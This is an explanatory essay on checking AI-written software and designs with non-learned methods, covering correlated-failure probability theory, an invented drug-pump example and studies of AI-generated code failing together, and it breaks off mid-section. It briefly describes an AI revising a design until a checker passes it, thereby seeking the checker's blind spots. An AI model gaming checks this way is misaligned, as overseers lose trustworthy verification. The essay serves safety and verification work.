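# Checking AI-designed systems with methods that are not themselves AI

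## What a non-learned check is and what it depends on

Verification means finding out whether a system does what it should. Before people rely on software, machines or circuits, engineers verify them by reasoning about the design, searching it with tools, running it, and asking colleagues to read it. AI models now write software and propose designs, and other AI models often judge the results. An *AI assessor* is a trained model, usually a language model, that judges whether a design or program is acceptable.

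Suppose one model designs a system and a second model assesses it. If both miss the same fault, the assessment makes people more confident in the system without making it safer. This can easily happen, because the two models may have learned from much the same text, or may be the same model given different instructions.

The errors of two parties are *correlated* when they coincide more often than the separate error rates would predict. The *joint miss rate* of a set of checks is the share of faults that all of them fail to report. Suppose a program contains 100 faults and each of two checks misses ten. If the misses are unrelated, about one fault should escape both checks. If both checks miss the same ten, all ten escape, and the second check has contributed nothing. Probability theory gives ways to calculate joint misses from assumptions about this overlap. A miss lets a fault through,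 whereas a false alarm wastes time. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines a false alarm as believing that a program has failed when it behaved appropriately.

One proposed remedy is to pair the AI assessor with a *non-learned method*, meaning a check whose verdict does not come from a trained machine model. The five most important are the model checker, the proof assistant, the static analyser, the physical test and the human reviewer. Human reviewers count, even though people learn, because their judgement does not come from a trained machine model. This gives some reason to hope that they make different mistakes than the AI assessor.

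### How the five methods reach a verdict

A model checker is a program that searches the reachable states of a system model for one that violates a stated property. A state is everything the system stores at one moment. If the program finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead to it.

The introductory guide to CBMC, a model checker for C programs, gives the example of a function that takes a number from 0 to 99 and returns the quarter of the range it lies in. An ordinary test tries the number 1 and expects the answer 1. When the user deletes the fixed number, CBMC considers every whole number the variable can hold and reports a failure at −2,147,483,547, which lies in no quarter. The user then adds an assumption that the number lies between 0 and 24, and CBMC reports success, which amounts to a proof for those 25 numbers. The proof does not cover the other three quarters, because nobody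 stated a property for them.

CBMC also follows loops only up to a limit. In another example from the guide, a loop doubles the size of a block of memory until the block is large enough. With a limit of four rounds, CBMC reports success, but this doesn't tell the programmer whether the loop works beyond those four rounds. When CBMC also checks that the loop has finished, it reports failure. A run of 64 rounds shows that the size grows past the largest number the machine can store and becomes zero. Doubling then has no effect, so the loop never ends.

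Many model checkers work on a description of the system that somebody has written separately. A lecture in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* warns that such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". In a tutorial on model checking, Merz recommends ordinary code review to confirm that the description matches the system, which makes one non-learned method depend on another.

**Proof assistants.** A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a theorem only when every step of its proof follows by fixed rules. The user states a theorem, such as "this program never returns a negative number", and someone supplies a proof. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, makes the final decision, and it applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) emphasizes this in *Prediction*, arguing that a language model may produce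 nonsense, but the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean checks only the first. The document also puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as proofs written to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem in a trusted file and run a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more kernels and confirms that it proves the theorem in the file. The user must still trust that the theorem in the file is the right one.

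A proof about a program also depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that is not itself proved but must be right for the proof to hold for the running system. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base for seL4, a verified operating-system core, including about 340 lines of low-level assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works to its specification. It advises anyone who worries about the proof to worry about these assumptions first, since a mistake by the prover is much less likely.

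A **static analyser** searches source code for faults by fixed rules, without running it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, compares it to a human code reviewer who never tires of looking for certain kinds of error. The agency's example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the memory it has reserved and corrupts whatever is stored next to it. A person can easily miss such a fault in the 100,000 or more lines of code that a modern drug pump may contain. A clean report means only that the tool found none of the patterns its rules cover, not that the program is correct.

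In a **physical test**, engineers run the real device under chosen conditions and compare the measured results with a pass threshold. This also tests the hardware, whose behavior is only assumed in a proof. But the verdict covers only the conditions they tried. The FDA considers comprehensive system testing of software to be beyond current methods for all but the simplest systems. It also notes that tests with real hardware usually have to wait for a finished prototype, late in development.

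Whoever runs a test also needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which testers call a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing, because without one a person has to decide whether what the system did was correct. Somebody has to prepare each of the possible oracles that William Howden listed in 1981, in a passage that DevelopSense reproduces: a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements.

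A human reviewer reads the design or the code and judges it. The FDA describes the usual arrangement as one team of engineers systematically reviewing software that another team wrote. The verdict covers what the reviewer looked at and understood, which is hard to establish afterwards. But a reviewer, unlike the tools, can ask whether the stated requirement is what the customer wanted.

### The verdict procedure and the checker's inputs

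Each method has two parts, and its value as a second check depends almost entirely on keeping them separate. The *verdict procedure* turns evidence into a pass or a fail, for example by applying the kernel's rules, searching through states, or comparing a measurement with a threshold. The *checker's inputs* are what the check takes as given: the specification, the system model, the test cases, the rules, the settings and the pass threshold. A *specification* states what a system must do, and a *formal* specification is one that a machine can check against.

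A check can reach its verdict without AI even when AI wrote its inputs. A language model can write a theorem for Lean as readily as it writes a program, and AI models now often write specifications, tests and rules. Lean's kernel still contains no trained model in such cases, but a model's misinterpretations can enter the check through these inputs.

Bad inputs are also an old problem, not one specific to AI. *Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, describes formally verified software for keeping aircraft from colliding. The proof guaranteed that the software worked if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft do not do. The essay concludes that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a faulty theorem prover. Kleppmann, who is much more optimistic about AI-written proofs, agrees that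 the difficulty moves to the specification. He expects AI to help write that too and considers the risk of something being lost in translation manageable, though this is an empirical question.

### An invented example: a drug pump with two faults

In an invented example, a hospital orders a pump that gives a painkiller when the patient presses a button. The hospital's rule is that no patient may receive more than 30 mg in 24 hours. An AI model writes the software in C, and an AI assessor approves it. The software has two faults.

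The first is an *integer overflow*, which happens when a calculation produces a whole number too large for the space reserved for it. The software multiplies the volume of a dose by the strength of the drug and rejects the dose if the result exceeds 30 mg. It calculates in microlitres and nanograms and stores the result in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. If the drug's strength is 10 mg per millilitre and a nurse mistakenly enters 300 ml, the result should be 3,000,000,000 nanograms. On most machines the stored number wraps round to −1,294,967,296, which is below the limit, so the software approves the dose.

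The second fault is that the model misread "no more than 30 mg in 24 hours" as "no more than 30 mg in any one dose". A patient who receives sixty doses of 1 mg in a day gets twice the permitted amount, yet each dose passes the check. The confusion is believable. According to its *System Operating Manual*, the LifeCare PCA pump, for instance, has a dose limit that staff set for a period of one or four hours, separate from the size of a single dose.

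A static analyser is well placed to find the overflow, and it needs no information about medicine to do so. MITRE's *CWE-190*, the entry on integer overflow in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates automated static analysis as highly effective against it.

CBMC would also report the overflow, but only under the right settings. According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC has checked signed arithmetic for overflow by default since version 6.0, but the check for unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, is a separate option. If the AI had chosen an unsigned type, an entry of 430 ml would have wrapped round to about 5 mg, and CBMC would have reported nothing by default. CBMC's *Property checking* describes a similar case, in which a program that converts a 16-bit number to 8 bits passes unless the user turns on one more check. The result also depends on the *harness*, the code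 that feeds inputs to the software under test. If its writer assumes that no one will enter more than 30 ml, because the drug vial holds no more, the calculation never overflows during the check and CBMC reports success.

The result from a proof assistant depends on the model of the system. If the proof concerns the C code with its 32-bit numbers, it fails because the prover cannot show that the multiplication stays in range. The proof of seL4 rules out arithmetic exceptions and undefined behaviour in this way, as a side effect of proving the code correct. If the model uses unlimited whole numbers instead, the multiplication cannot overflow in the model and the proof succeeds.

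A physical test catches the overflow only if someone thinks to enter an absurd volume. The obvious tests, with volumes just below and just above the 3 ml that contain 30 mg, give the right answers. MITRE rates testing from the outside as moderately effective, even with large numbers of varied inputs. It rates manual analysis in general highly, but lists manual review of source code as cost-effective only for partial coverage. These ratings are not backed by counts of faults, so they are a rough guide at best.

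The methods are much worse at catching the wrong limit when the AI that misread the rule also wrote the inputs for each check, or when a second AI wrote them from the first one's summary.

| Method | Where the limit enters | Result when that input repeats the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker | The property "no dose exceeds 30 mg" | No violation (once the overflow is mended) |
| Proof assistant | A theorem to the same effect | A valid proof |
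| Static analyser | Nowhere, unless someone writes a special rule | Nothing to report |
| Physical test | The threshold: the pump must refuse a dose of 31 mg | Pass |
| Human reviewer | The requirements document beside the code | Approval, unless the reviewer goes back to the hospital's own rule |

A specification like this one is *weak*, meaning that it accepts some wrong behaviour along with the right. More searching or a stricter kernel would not help, because the software does exactly what the specification requires. More precise measurement would not help either. A Hospira manual for the LifeCare pump defines accuracy as the largest permitted error from a targeted or displayed amount. Our imaginary pump could deliver each of its sixty doses perfectly and do very well on that measure while the patient received an overdose.

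If someone who has read the hospital's rule writes the property instead, as "the total over any 24 hours stays at or below 30 mg", the same model checker finds a violation at the thirty-first dose of 1 mg. The improvement comes entirely from having a different person write the property. Working with the University of Pennsylvania and a Fraunhofer research centre, the FDA has developed safety models and reference specifications for real pumps, which manufacturers can adapt to check their own products. A specification from outside the manufacturer does not carry over the manufacturer's misreading, although whoever adapts it can introduce a new one.

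Of the participants in the table, only the reviewer might notice the mistake without a new input. In discussing integer overflow, MITRE similarly suggests that manual methods may do better than strictly automated ones on weaknesses related to design and business rules. But this advantage depends on what the reviewer reads. A reviewer who checks the code against the AI's summary of the requirements has much the same limitation as the model checker.

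Any result about pairing an AI assessor with another kind of check should therefore be judged by whether the second check catches faults that the assessor misses, and by who wrote the second check's inputs.

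## What probability theory says about two checks missing the same fault

Two checks will miss few of the same faults only if different faults are hard for each to detect. Having separate people or separate AI models build the checks does not guarantee this, as a short piece of probability theory from the 1980s shows.

The theory grew out of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts seldom wear out at the same time. Software fails because of mistakes made in writing it rather than wear, and two teams can easily make the same mistake.

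### Two checks of the same kind

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could each write a given program. θ(x) is the share of these programmers whose program would fail on input x. This share varies between inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of flight control software, where landing in turbulent wind is harder to program for than level flight in calm air.

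Now choose two programmers at random and let them work without any contact. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the choices are unrelated, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Inputs vary in service, so the calculation needs the average over all of them, written E. One program then fails with probability E[θ], and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore:

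P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, two programs written in complete isolation are more likely to fail together than that product implies.

Eckhardt and Lee use a model to show that programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. This correlation has little to do with how often programs fail. If each input caused exactly half of the programs to fail, failures would be very common but still independent. Failures of highly reliable programs can be strongly correlated if they all occur on the same few inputs.

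Littlewood and colleagues apply the same calculation to checks on a single program. They replace the inputs with faults, so θ(i) becomes the chance that a method fails to find fault i. If someone applies the same method twice, both attempts miss a randomly chosen fault with probability (E[θ])² + Var(θ). The second attempt therefore finds fewer new faults than multiplying the average miss probabilities suggests. For example, when one AI model reviews the same code twice, the faults it missed the first time are mostly those it is bad at finding. In the extreme case, a static analyser reports a given fault either every time or never, so a second run with the same settings finds nothing new.

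### Two different methods

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to programs that teams write in deliberately different ways. Each way of working now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a given case both fail with probability θA × θB, and averaging over all cases gives:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two methods together then do better than they would if their failures were independent.

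This is the best theoretical argument for pairing an AI assessor with a non-learned method. It depends on differences like the one between the drug pump's two faults, one suited to a static analyser and the other to a reader of the hospital's rule. But the formula shows only that the covariance can be negative. Whether real tools and real AI reviewers differ in this way has to be measured.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider it debatable whether anyone can make two programs different enough to get a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues are more hopeful about getting one with two fault-finding methods. They also think the covariance is easier to estimate for these methods, since an experimenter can run both on the same known faults and count what each one misses.

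Such a count can mislead because it treats all faults alike. A method may find many faults that almost never cause a failure and miss one that causes a failure every week. Littlewood and colleagues repeat the calculation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail. The mathematics is the same, but the method that finds the most faults may not improve reliability the most.

### What the formulas mean in numbers

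Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of faults are ordinary and 1% are hard, and that each of two checks misses 1% of the ordinary faults and 90% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90%, or 1.89%, of all faults.

If the misses were independent, both checks would miss the same fault with probability 1.89% × 1.89%, or about 0.036%. If the same faults are hard for both checks, both miss an ordinary fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and a hard one with probability 0.9 × 0.9. Since 99% of faults are ordinary and 1% are hard, the joint miss rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.82%. This is 23 times the rate if the misses were independent.

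Now suppose that each check has its own 1% of hard faults and that no fault is hard for both. Then 98% of faults are ordinary for both checks and 2% are hard for exactly one. The joint miss rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.028%, which is a little lower than if the checks missed faults independently.

| Assumption about the two checks | Joint miss rate | Missed by both, out of 100,000 faults |
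|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.036% | 36 |
| The same faults are hard for both | 0.82% | 820 |
| Different faults are hard for each | 0.028% | 28 |
| Different hard faults, plus a 0.5% chance of a shared wrong specification | 0.53% | 528 |

Wrongly assuming independence can understate the joint miss rate by far more than it can overstate it. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe independence as a single point on a range that runs from failures that never coincide to failures that always do. In this example, if failures are independent, both checks miss 36 faults in 100,000. If failures always coincide, both miss 1,890 in 100,000 (1.89%), which is 53 times as many. If failures never coincide, the joint miss rate is zero, an improvement of only 36 in 100,000 over independence.

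In this example, improving the second check also helps much more on the hard faults than on the ordinary ones. Suppose the same faults are hard for both checks, and someone improves the second check so that it catches every ordinary fault. Its own miss rate falls by more than half, from 1.89% to 0.90%, but the joint miss rate barely changes, because only 10 of the 820 faults that both checks miss are ordinary. If the second check's miss rate on the hard faults were halved instead, the number of faults that both checks miss would fall by about 400. A customer therefore learns very little about a checker's value as a second check from the overall accuracy its vendor advertises.

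The last row of the table concerns the checker's inputs. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that both checks rely on the same wrong specification and that it permits the fault. If so, both will miss the fault. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.028%, or about 0.53%. Replacing the second check with one that makes no mistakes of its own would lower this only to 0.5%. A one-in-3,600 chance of such a shared specification would be enough to double the joint miss rate of 0.028%.

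The 0.53% figure is an average over many projects. In any one project, the specification either permits the fault, as the drug pump's did, or it doesn't.

All these formulas assume that faults occur by chance, at rates that do not depend on the checks. If an AI revises its design until a checker accepts it, the AI is in effect searching for faults the checker misses, and this can raise the joint miss rate far above any value in the table.

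### When one check might be perfect

The Littlewood-Miller formula requires the covariance, which engineers seldom have for a particular pair. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid needing it for one special arrangement. One of them had worked in the early 1990s on assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has a primary and a secondary system, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of mistakes. It was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 *demands*, which are occasions when it must act. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

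Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and describe it by pfdA, its probability of failure on demand. They describe the simple channel B by pnpB, the probability that it is not perfect. A perfect channel is one that never fails, however long it runs. They prove that:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pfdA × pnpB

The system fails only if both channels fail, so it cannot fail if B is perfect. For an imperfect B, Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once pfdA and pnpB are known, because B's imperfection is the same on every demand and so gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular one. The covariance disappears because pnpB, unlike θB, does not vary from case to case.

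If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a one in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two numbers is valid here, but it would not be if both were failure rates.

Most of the difficulty now lies in defining perfection and estimating its probability. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect only if it meets the true requirement, meaning what the system should do, whatever the documents say. They explicitly do not equate a valid proof of correctness with perfection, because the specification may be flawed. A proof can still make people more confident that channel B is perfect, and so lower their estimate of pnpB. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

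The bound was developed for protection systems and applies to assessing designs only by analogy. In the analogy, a demand is a faulty design submitted for assessment. Channel A is the AI assessor, which misses some fraction of faulty designs. Channel B is the non-learned method and all its inputs. It is perfect only if it never passes a design that violates the true requirement. A model checker given the pump's misread dose limit is therefore imperfect.

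The analogy holds best if someone writes the specification once and uses it for every design, as a regulator might do for drug pumps. B's imperfection is then a fixed fact about B, as the proof requires. The analogy is much weaker if an AI model writes a new theorem or property for each design. The specification may then be right for easy designs and wrong for difficult ones, which the AI assessor is also likely to misjudge. In that case, B's failures depend on the design, and the calculation must include the covariance again.

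Using two checks also raises more false alarms. The joint miss rate matters only if people act whenever either check rejects a design, and under that rule a sound design must pass both. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of sound designs, engineers may have to investigate up to 10% of them needlessly. They will be tempted to ignore one check unless the other agrees, but then they will miss the faults that only one check detects.

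Littlewood and Rushby describe such a case. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled the fuel pumps kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the flight warning computer suppressed that unit's low-fuel alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have added this condition to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the separate unit trigger the warning on its own.

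### Doubts about both checks at once

The bound takes pfdA and pnpB as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and a reason to doubt one channel may also be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an assessor who sees channel A fail in testing and begins to wonder whether its developers understood the requirements. If both channels work from the same requirements, the assessor should also become less confident that B is perfect. The events are still independent for given values of pfdA and pnpB, but the assessor's beliefs about those values are positively correlated, so the average of the product pfdA × pnpB is larger than the product of the two averages.

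Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for this link is something the channels have in common, such as a shared part or a shared reading of the requirements. They put all such worries into a single probability, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if any of them turns out to be justified. This gives:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels when no common cause affects them. The last row of the table above shows the same calculation with C = 0.5%.

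In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is one in 100,000, PA is one in 1,000 and PB is one in 100. The bound is about one in 50,000, and half of it comes from C. If engineers then improve both PA and PB to one in 10,000, their product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound stays at about one in 100,000 because of C. Assessors in Britain commonly reject any claim that a whole system's probability of failure is below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an admission that some doubt about the top-level requirements will always remain. There is no comparable experience for choosing a value of C when an AI model reads the requirements and writes the specification.

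Littlewood and Povyakalo propose a method that requires less from the assessor. They discuss engineers who wanted to claim that a two-channel protection system would fail at most once in a million demands. The engineers had multiplied the two channels' estimated failure probabilities, one in 10,000 and one in 100, and argued that these estimates were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about a very different matter, whether the channels fail independently. They instead ask the assessor for one extra number, the probability that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent.

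Even a small doubt about independence greatly raises the upper bound on the probability that both channels fail on the same demand. Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and that the assessor is 90% sure that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, there is a 10% chance that the second channel fails whenever the first does. The bound is then about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million under independence. If the system goes on to survive 2,000 demands, the bound improves to about one in 50,000.

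Testing can make up for the doubt, but it may take many tests. With channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, an assessor with a 10% doubt must see 43,667 demands without a failure before accepting a claimed failure rate of one in a million. An assessor with a 1% doubt needs only 1,055. By analogy, someone who pairs an AI assessor with a proof assistant would do well to run the pair on thousands of designs with known faults before multiplying their miss rates. Good arguments for why the two checks differ would also help by reducing the initial doubt.

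In 2013 the same pair showed how to apply the bound with a possibly perfect channel when an assessor holds separate beliefs about the two numbers, without assuming that those beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pfdA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that pnpB is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

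Testing also can never establish that a program is perfect. A program that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in ten billion uses. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, report that under their earlier, very cautious approach, an assessor might gain no confidence in perfection even after an infinite number of successful tests. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure rate below some very small number ε. For a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 would give a 99% chance of no failure in the system's life. The new bound on the system's failure rate is ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pA is the failure rate of channel A and pB is the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect. For some values, this bound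 is less pessimistic than the old one and improves faster as successful tests accumulate. However, it doesn't account for errors in the requirement unless the tests are based on the correct requirement.

### AI-written programs that fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together much more often than independence predicts.

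In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They kept the original specification, for a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and asked each for one program. As in 1986, programs had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the main test, and 48 passed.

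On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently. Among the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found 121 in which the two failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems.

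The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest one if the points form a triangle with one very wide angle. Models from different companies made this mistake in Python, Rust and Pascal, so changing the programming language gave little protection against it.

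Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that programs will almost inevitably fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. The size of this excess and its effect on reliability are therefore more informative than its existence. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and combined the outputs in each group by vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

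The gain from voting is real, but much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Independence predicts 115 joint failures across all 1,128 possible pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so an average group should have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, but it failed on 131. A good part of the improvement also came from outvoting one bad program, since the worst of the 48 accounts for more than half of all the failures. Voting removed the mistakes that only this program made, but not those it shared with others, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

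Some of the other failures relate to the checker's inputs. The specification is unclear about how to measure an angle, and two correct readings give different answers when a value is extremely close to a threshold. Ron and colleagues counted a program as failing if it disagreed with a reference program they had written. The reference program uses one of the two readings, so a "failure" here may only mean that an agent used the other. If an AI had written the reference program too, it might well have read the specification as the other agents did, and the difference between the readings would have gone unnoticed.

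One program, written only once by each configuration, is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They collected five programs for each combination and discarded those that failed three basic tests.

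They then measured the reliability gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. If the expected gain is ten points and voting achieves four, the score is 0.4. Increasing the group from three programs to five barely changed the score, from 0.43 to 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the score fell to 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. Changing the language helped a little. Changing the prompt, such as by telling the model to be creative, hardly helped, so it is a poor substitute for using a different model.

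The correlation was stronger on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion is most valuable. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the 34 had the same underlying flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were laid out on it.

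Neither study can show how much of the correlation comes from the problems and how much from the models' shared training. Both use a baseline in which a program is equally likely to fail on any input. Difficult inputs would make programs fail whether humans or language models wrote them, and this alone would push the scores below 1.

### Whether a second model is still worth having

People have argued about the value of N-version programming since long before AI models wrote code. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, describe opponents who think that better engineering of a single version would achieve as much at lower cost, and supporters who reply that this is unproven. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement about how much.

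A second program or review from an AI model now costs very little compared with the wages of another team. Nogueira and colleagues found that, in groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with different models than with copies of themselves. Choosing the models carefully also matters. Their least correlated pair reached a score of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture is most useful as protection against an unusually bad program, which a customer may be unable to recognize beforehand.

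The most serious objection is that no combination in Nogueira and colleagues' study beat the best single model. The best pair had a reliability of 0.97, and the stronger of its two members reached 0.98 alone. This is a good reason to find the best model first when writing programs, but it applies poorly to checking. In a vote, two weak programs can outvote a strong one. On a case that 90% of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 97% of the time, according to Eckhardt and Lee's formula for three versions (3 × 0.9² − 2 × 0.9³). Two checks don't have to vote, and if either one can stop a design, adding a weak check can never increase missed faults, though it can increase false alarms.

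A second AI assessor from a different company is therefore worth having, especially where false alarms do little harm. But multiplying the two assessors' miss rates is not a sound way to estimate how often both will miss a fault. Engineers also can't apply a score of 0.44 from one set of problems to another system, because the score depends on the models and problems tested. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models. The stronger models they did test failed in ways that were more distinct from the others', so the figures may improve with newer models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

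The problems in that study came from programming contests, which have clear statements and a single correct answer, and the researchers removed six problems that allowed several valid outputs. They argue that such tasks are a best case for independence, since real projects add ambiguity and changing requirements. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Because the requirement was fixed and there were human-written solutions to compare against, the models had almost no chance to share a wrong specification. The study can therefore measure how often models make the same mistake in solving a stated problem, but not C, the rate at which they would agree on the wrong problem to solve, which outweighed everything else in the worked example.

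The results on contest tasks also don't measure the covariance between an AI assessor and a non-learned method, because every program in the comparison came from a language model. Estimating that covariance requires running both on the same faulty code and counting the faults that neither reports.

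## Experiments that set AI reviewers and fixed tools on the same code

When researchers run an AI reviewer and a fixed tool on code with known faults, each fault falls into one of four groups: both methods report it, only the AI does, only the tool does, or neither does. Someone who already uses an AI reviewer will care most about the share of its misses that the tool catches.

Most published comparisons give only a total for each method, so it is unclear how many faults both methods caught. In the few that give enough detail to count the faults only the tool caught, the results vary widely. In one, the tool caught 16 of the 23 faults that the AI missed, and in two others it caught none. Much of the difference comes from whether the tool could detect the kind of fault the AI missed.

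### Faults that break a rule outside the code

Zietsman (2026) planted one fault in each of fifteen short Python functions and compared AI assessors with *executable scenarios*. A scenario is a test in structured English that gives a starting situation, an action and the required result. A program runs the test and compares the outcome with the required result, so no trained model decides whether the code passes. The AI assessors read each function five times without any specification.

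The first five faults were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude, Anthropic's model, found all of them in every run, so using the scenarios did not uncover any more.

The next five broke professional conventions. One function used a straight line to estimate an interest rate between two known points, where bond markets use a logarithmic formula. Claude missed this in all five runs, and each time flagged possibly unsorted data instead. Comments in the code originally stated the conventions, but Zietsman removed those comments after realising that they gave Claude a specification to compare the code with.

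The last experiment used five more such faults and four AI assessors. The table shows how many of five runs found each fault.

| Subject of the planted fault | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
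| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four assessors missed the medical rule in every run. In the American coding system for diagnoses, a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis. Nothing in the program indicates this rule. Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed the same two faults. In the aviation function, the reserves for jets and piston aircraft were swapped, and Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones.

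The scenarios caught all fifteen faults, but Zietsman acknowledges that their author already knew where the faults were, so the result is not a detection rate. It shows only that someone who knows a rule can write it in a form that a machine will apply every time. If Claude had written the fuel scenario, it would probably have put the swapped values in, and the faulty function would have passed.

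The experiments are also very small, and their results are easily skewed. Amazon Q at first found the gas fault in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman deleted an unused line that served as a hint. Gemini's reviews had to be repeated because it had read the specification files on the computer's disk. Every function contained a fault, so the experiments can't show how often the assessors would reject correct code.

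### Tools that cannot detect the fault

A tool that works very differently from a language model can still be no help in finding the faults that the model misses. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five language models write 250 pieces of code for security-sensitive tasks. Their own tool picks out suspicious lines and passes them to a *solver*, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of conditions. The solver found numbers that met the conditions for a fault in 90 of the 250 pieces, and Blain and Noiseux call these findings "formally proven".

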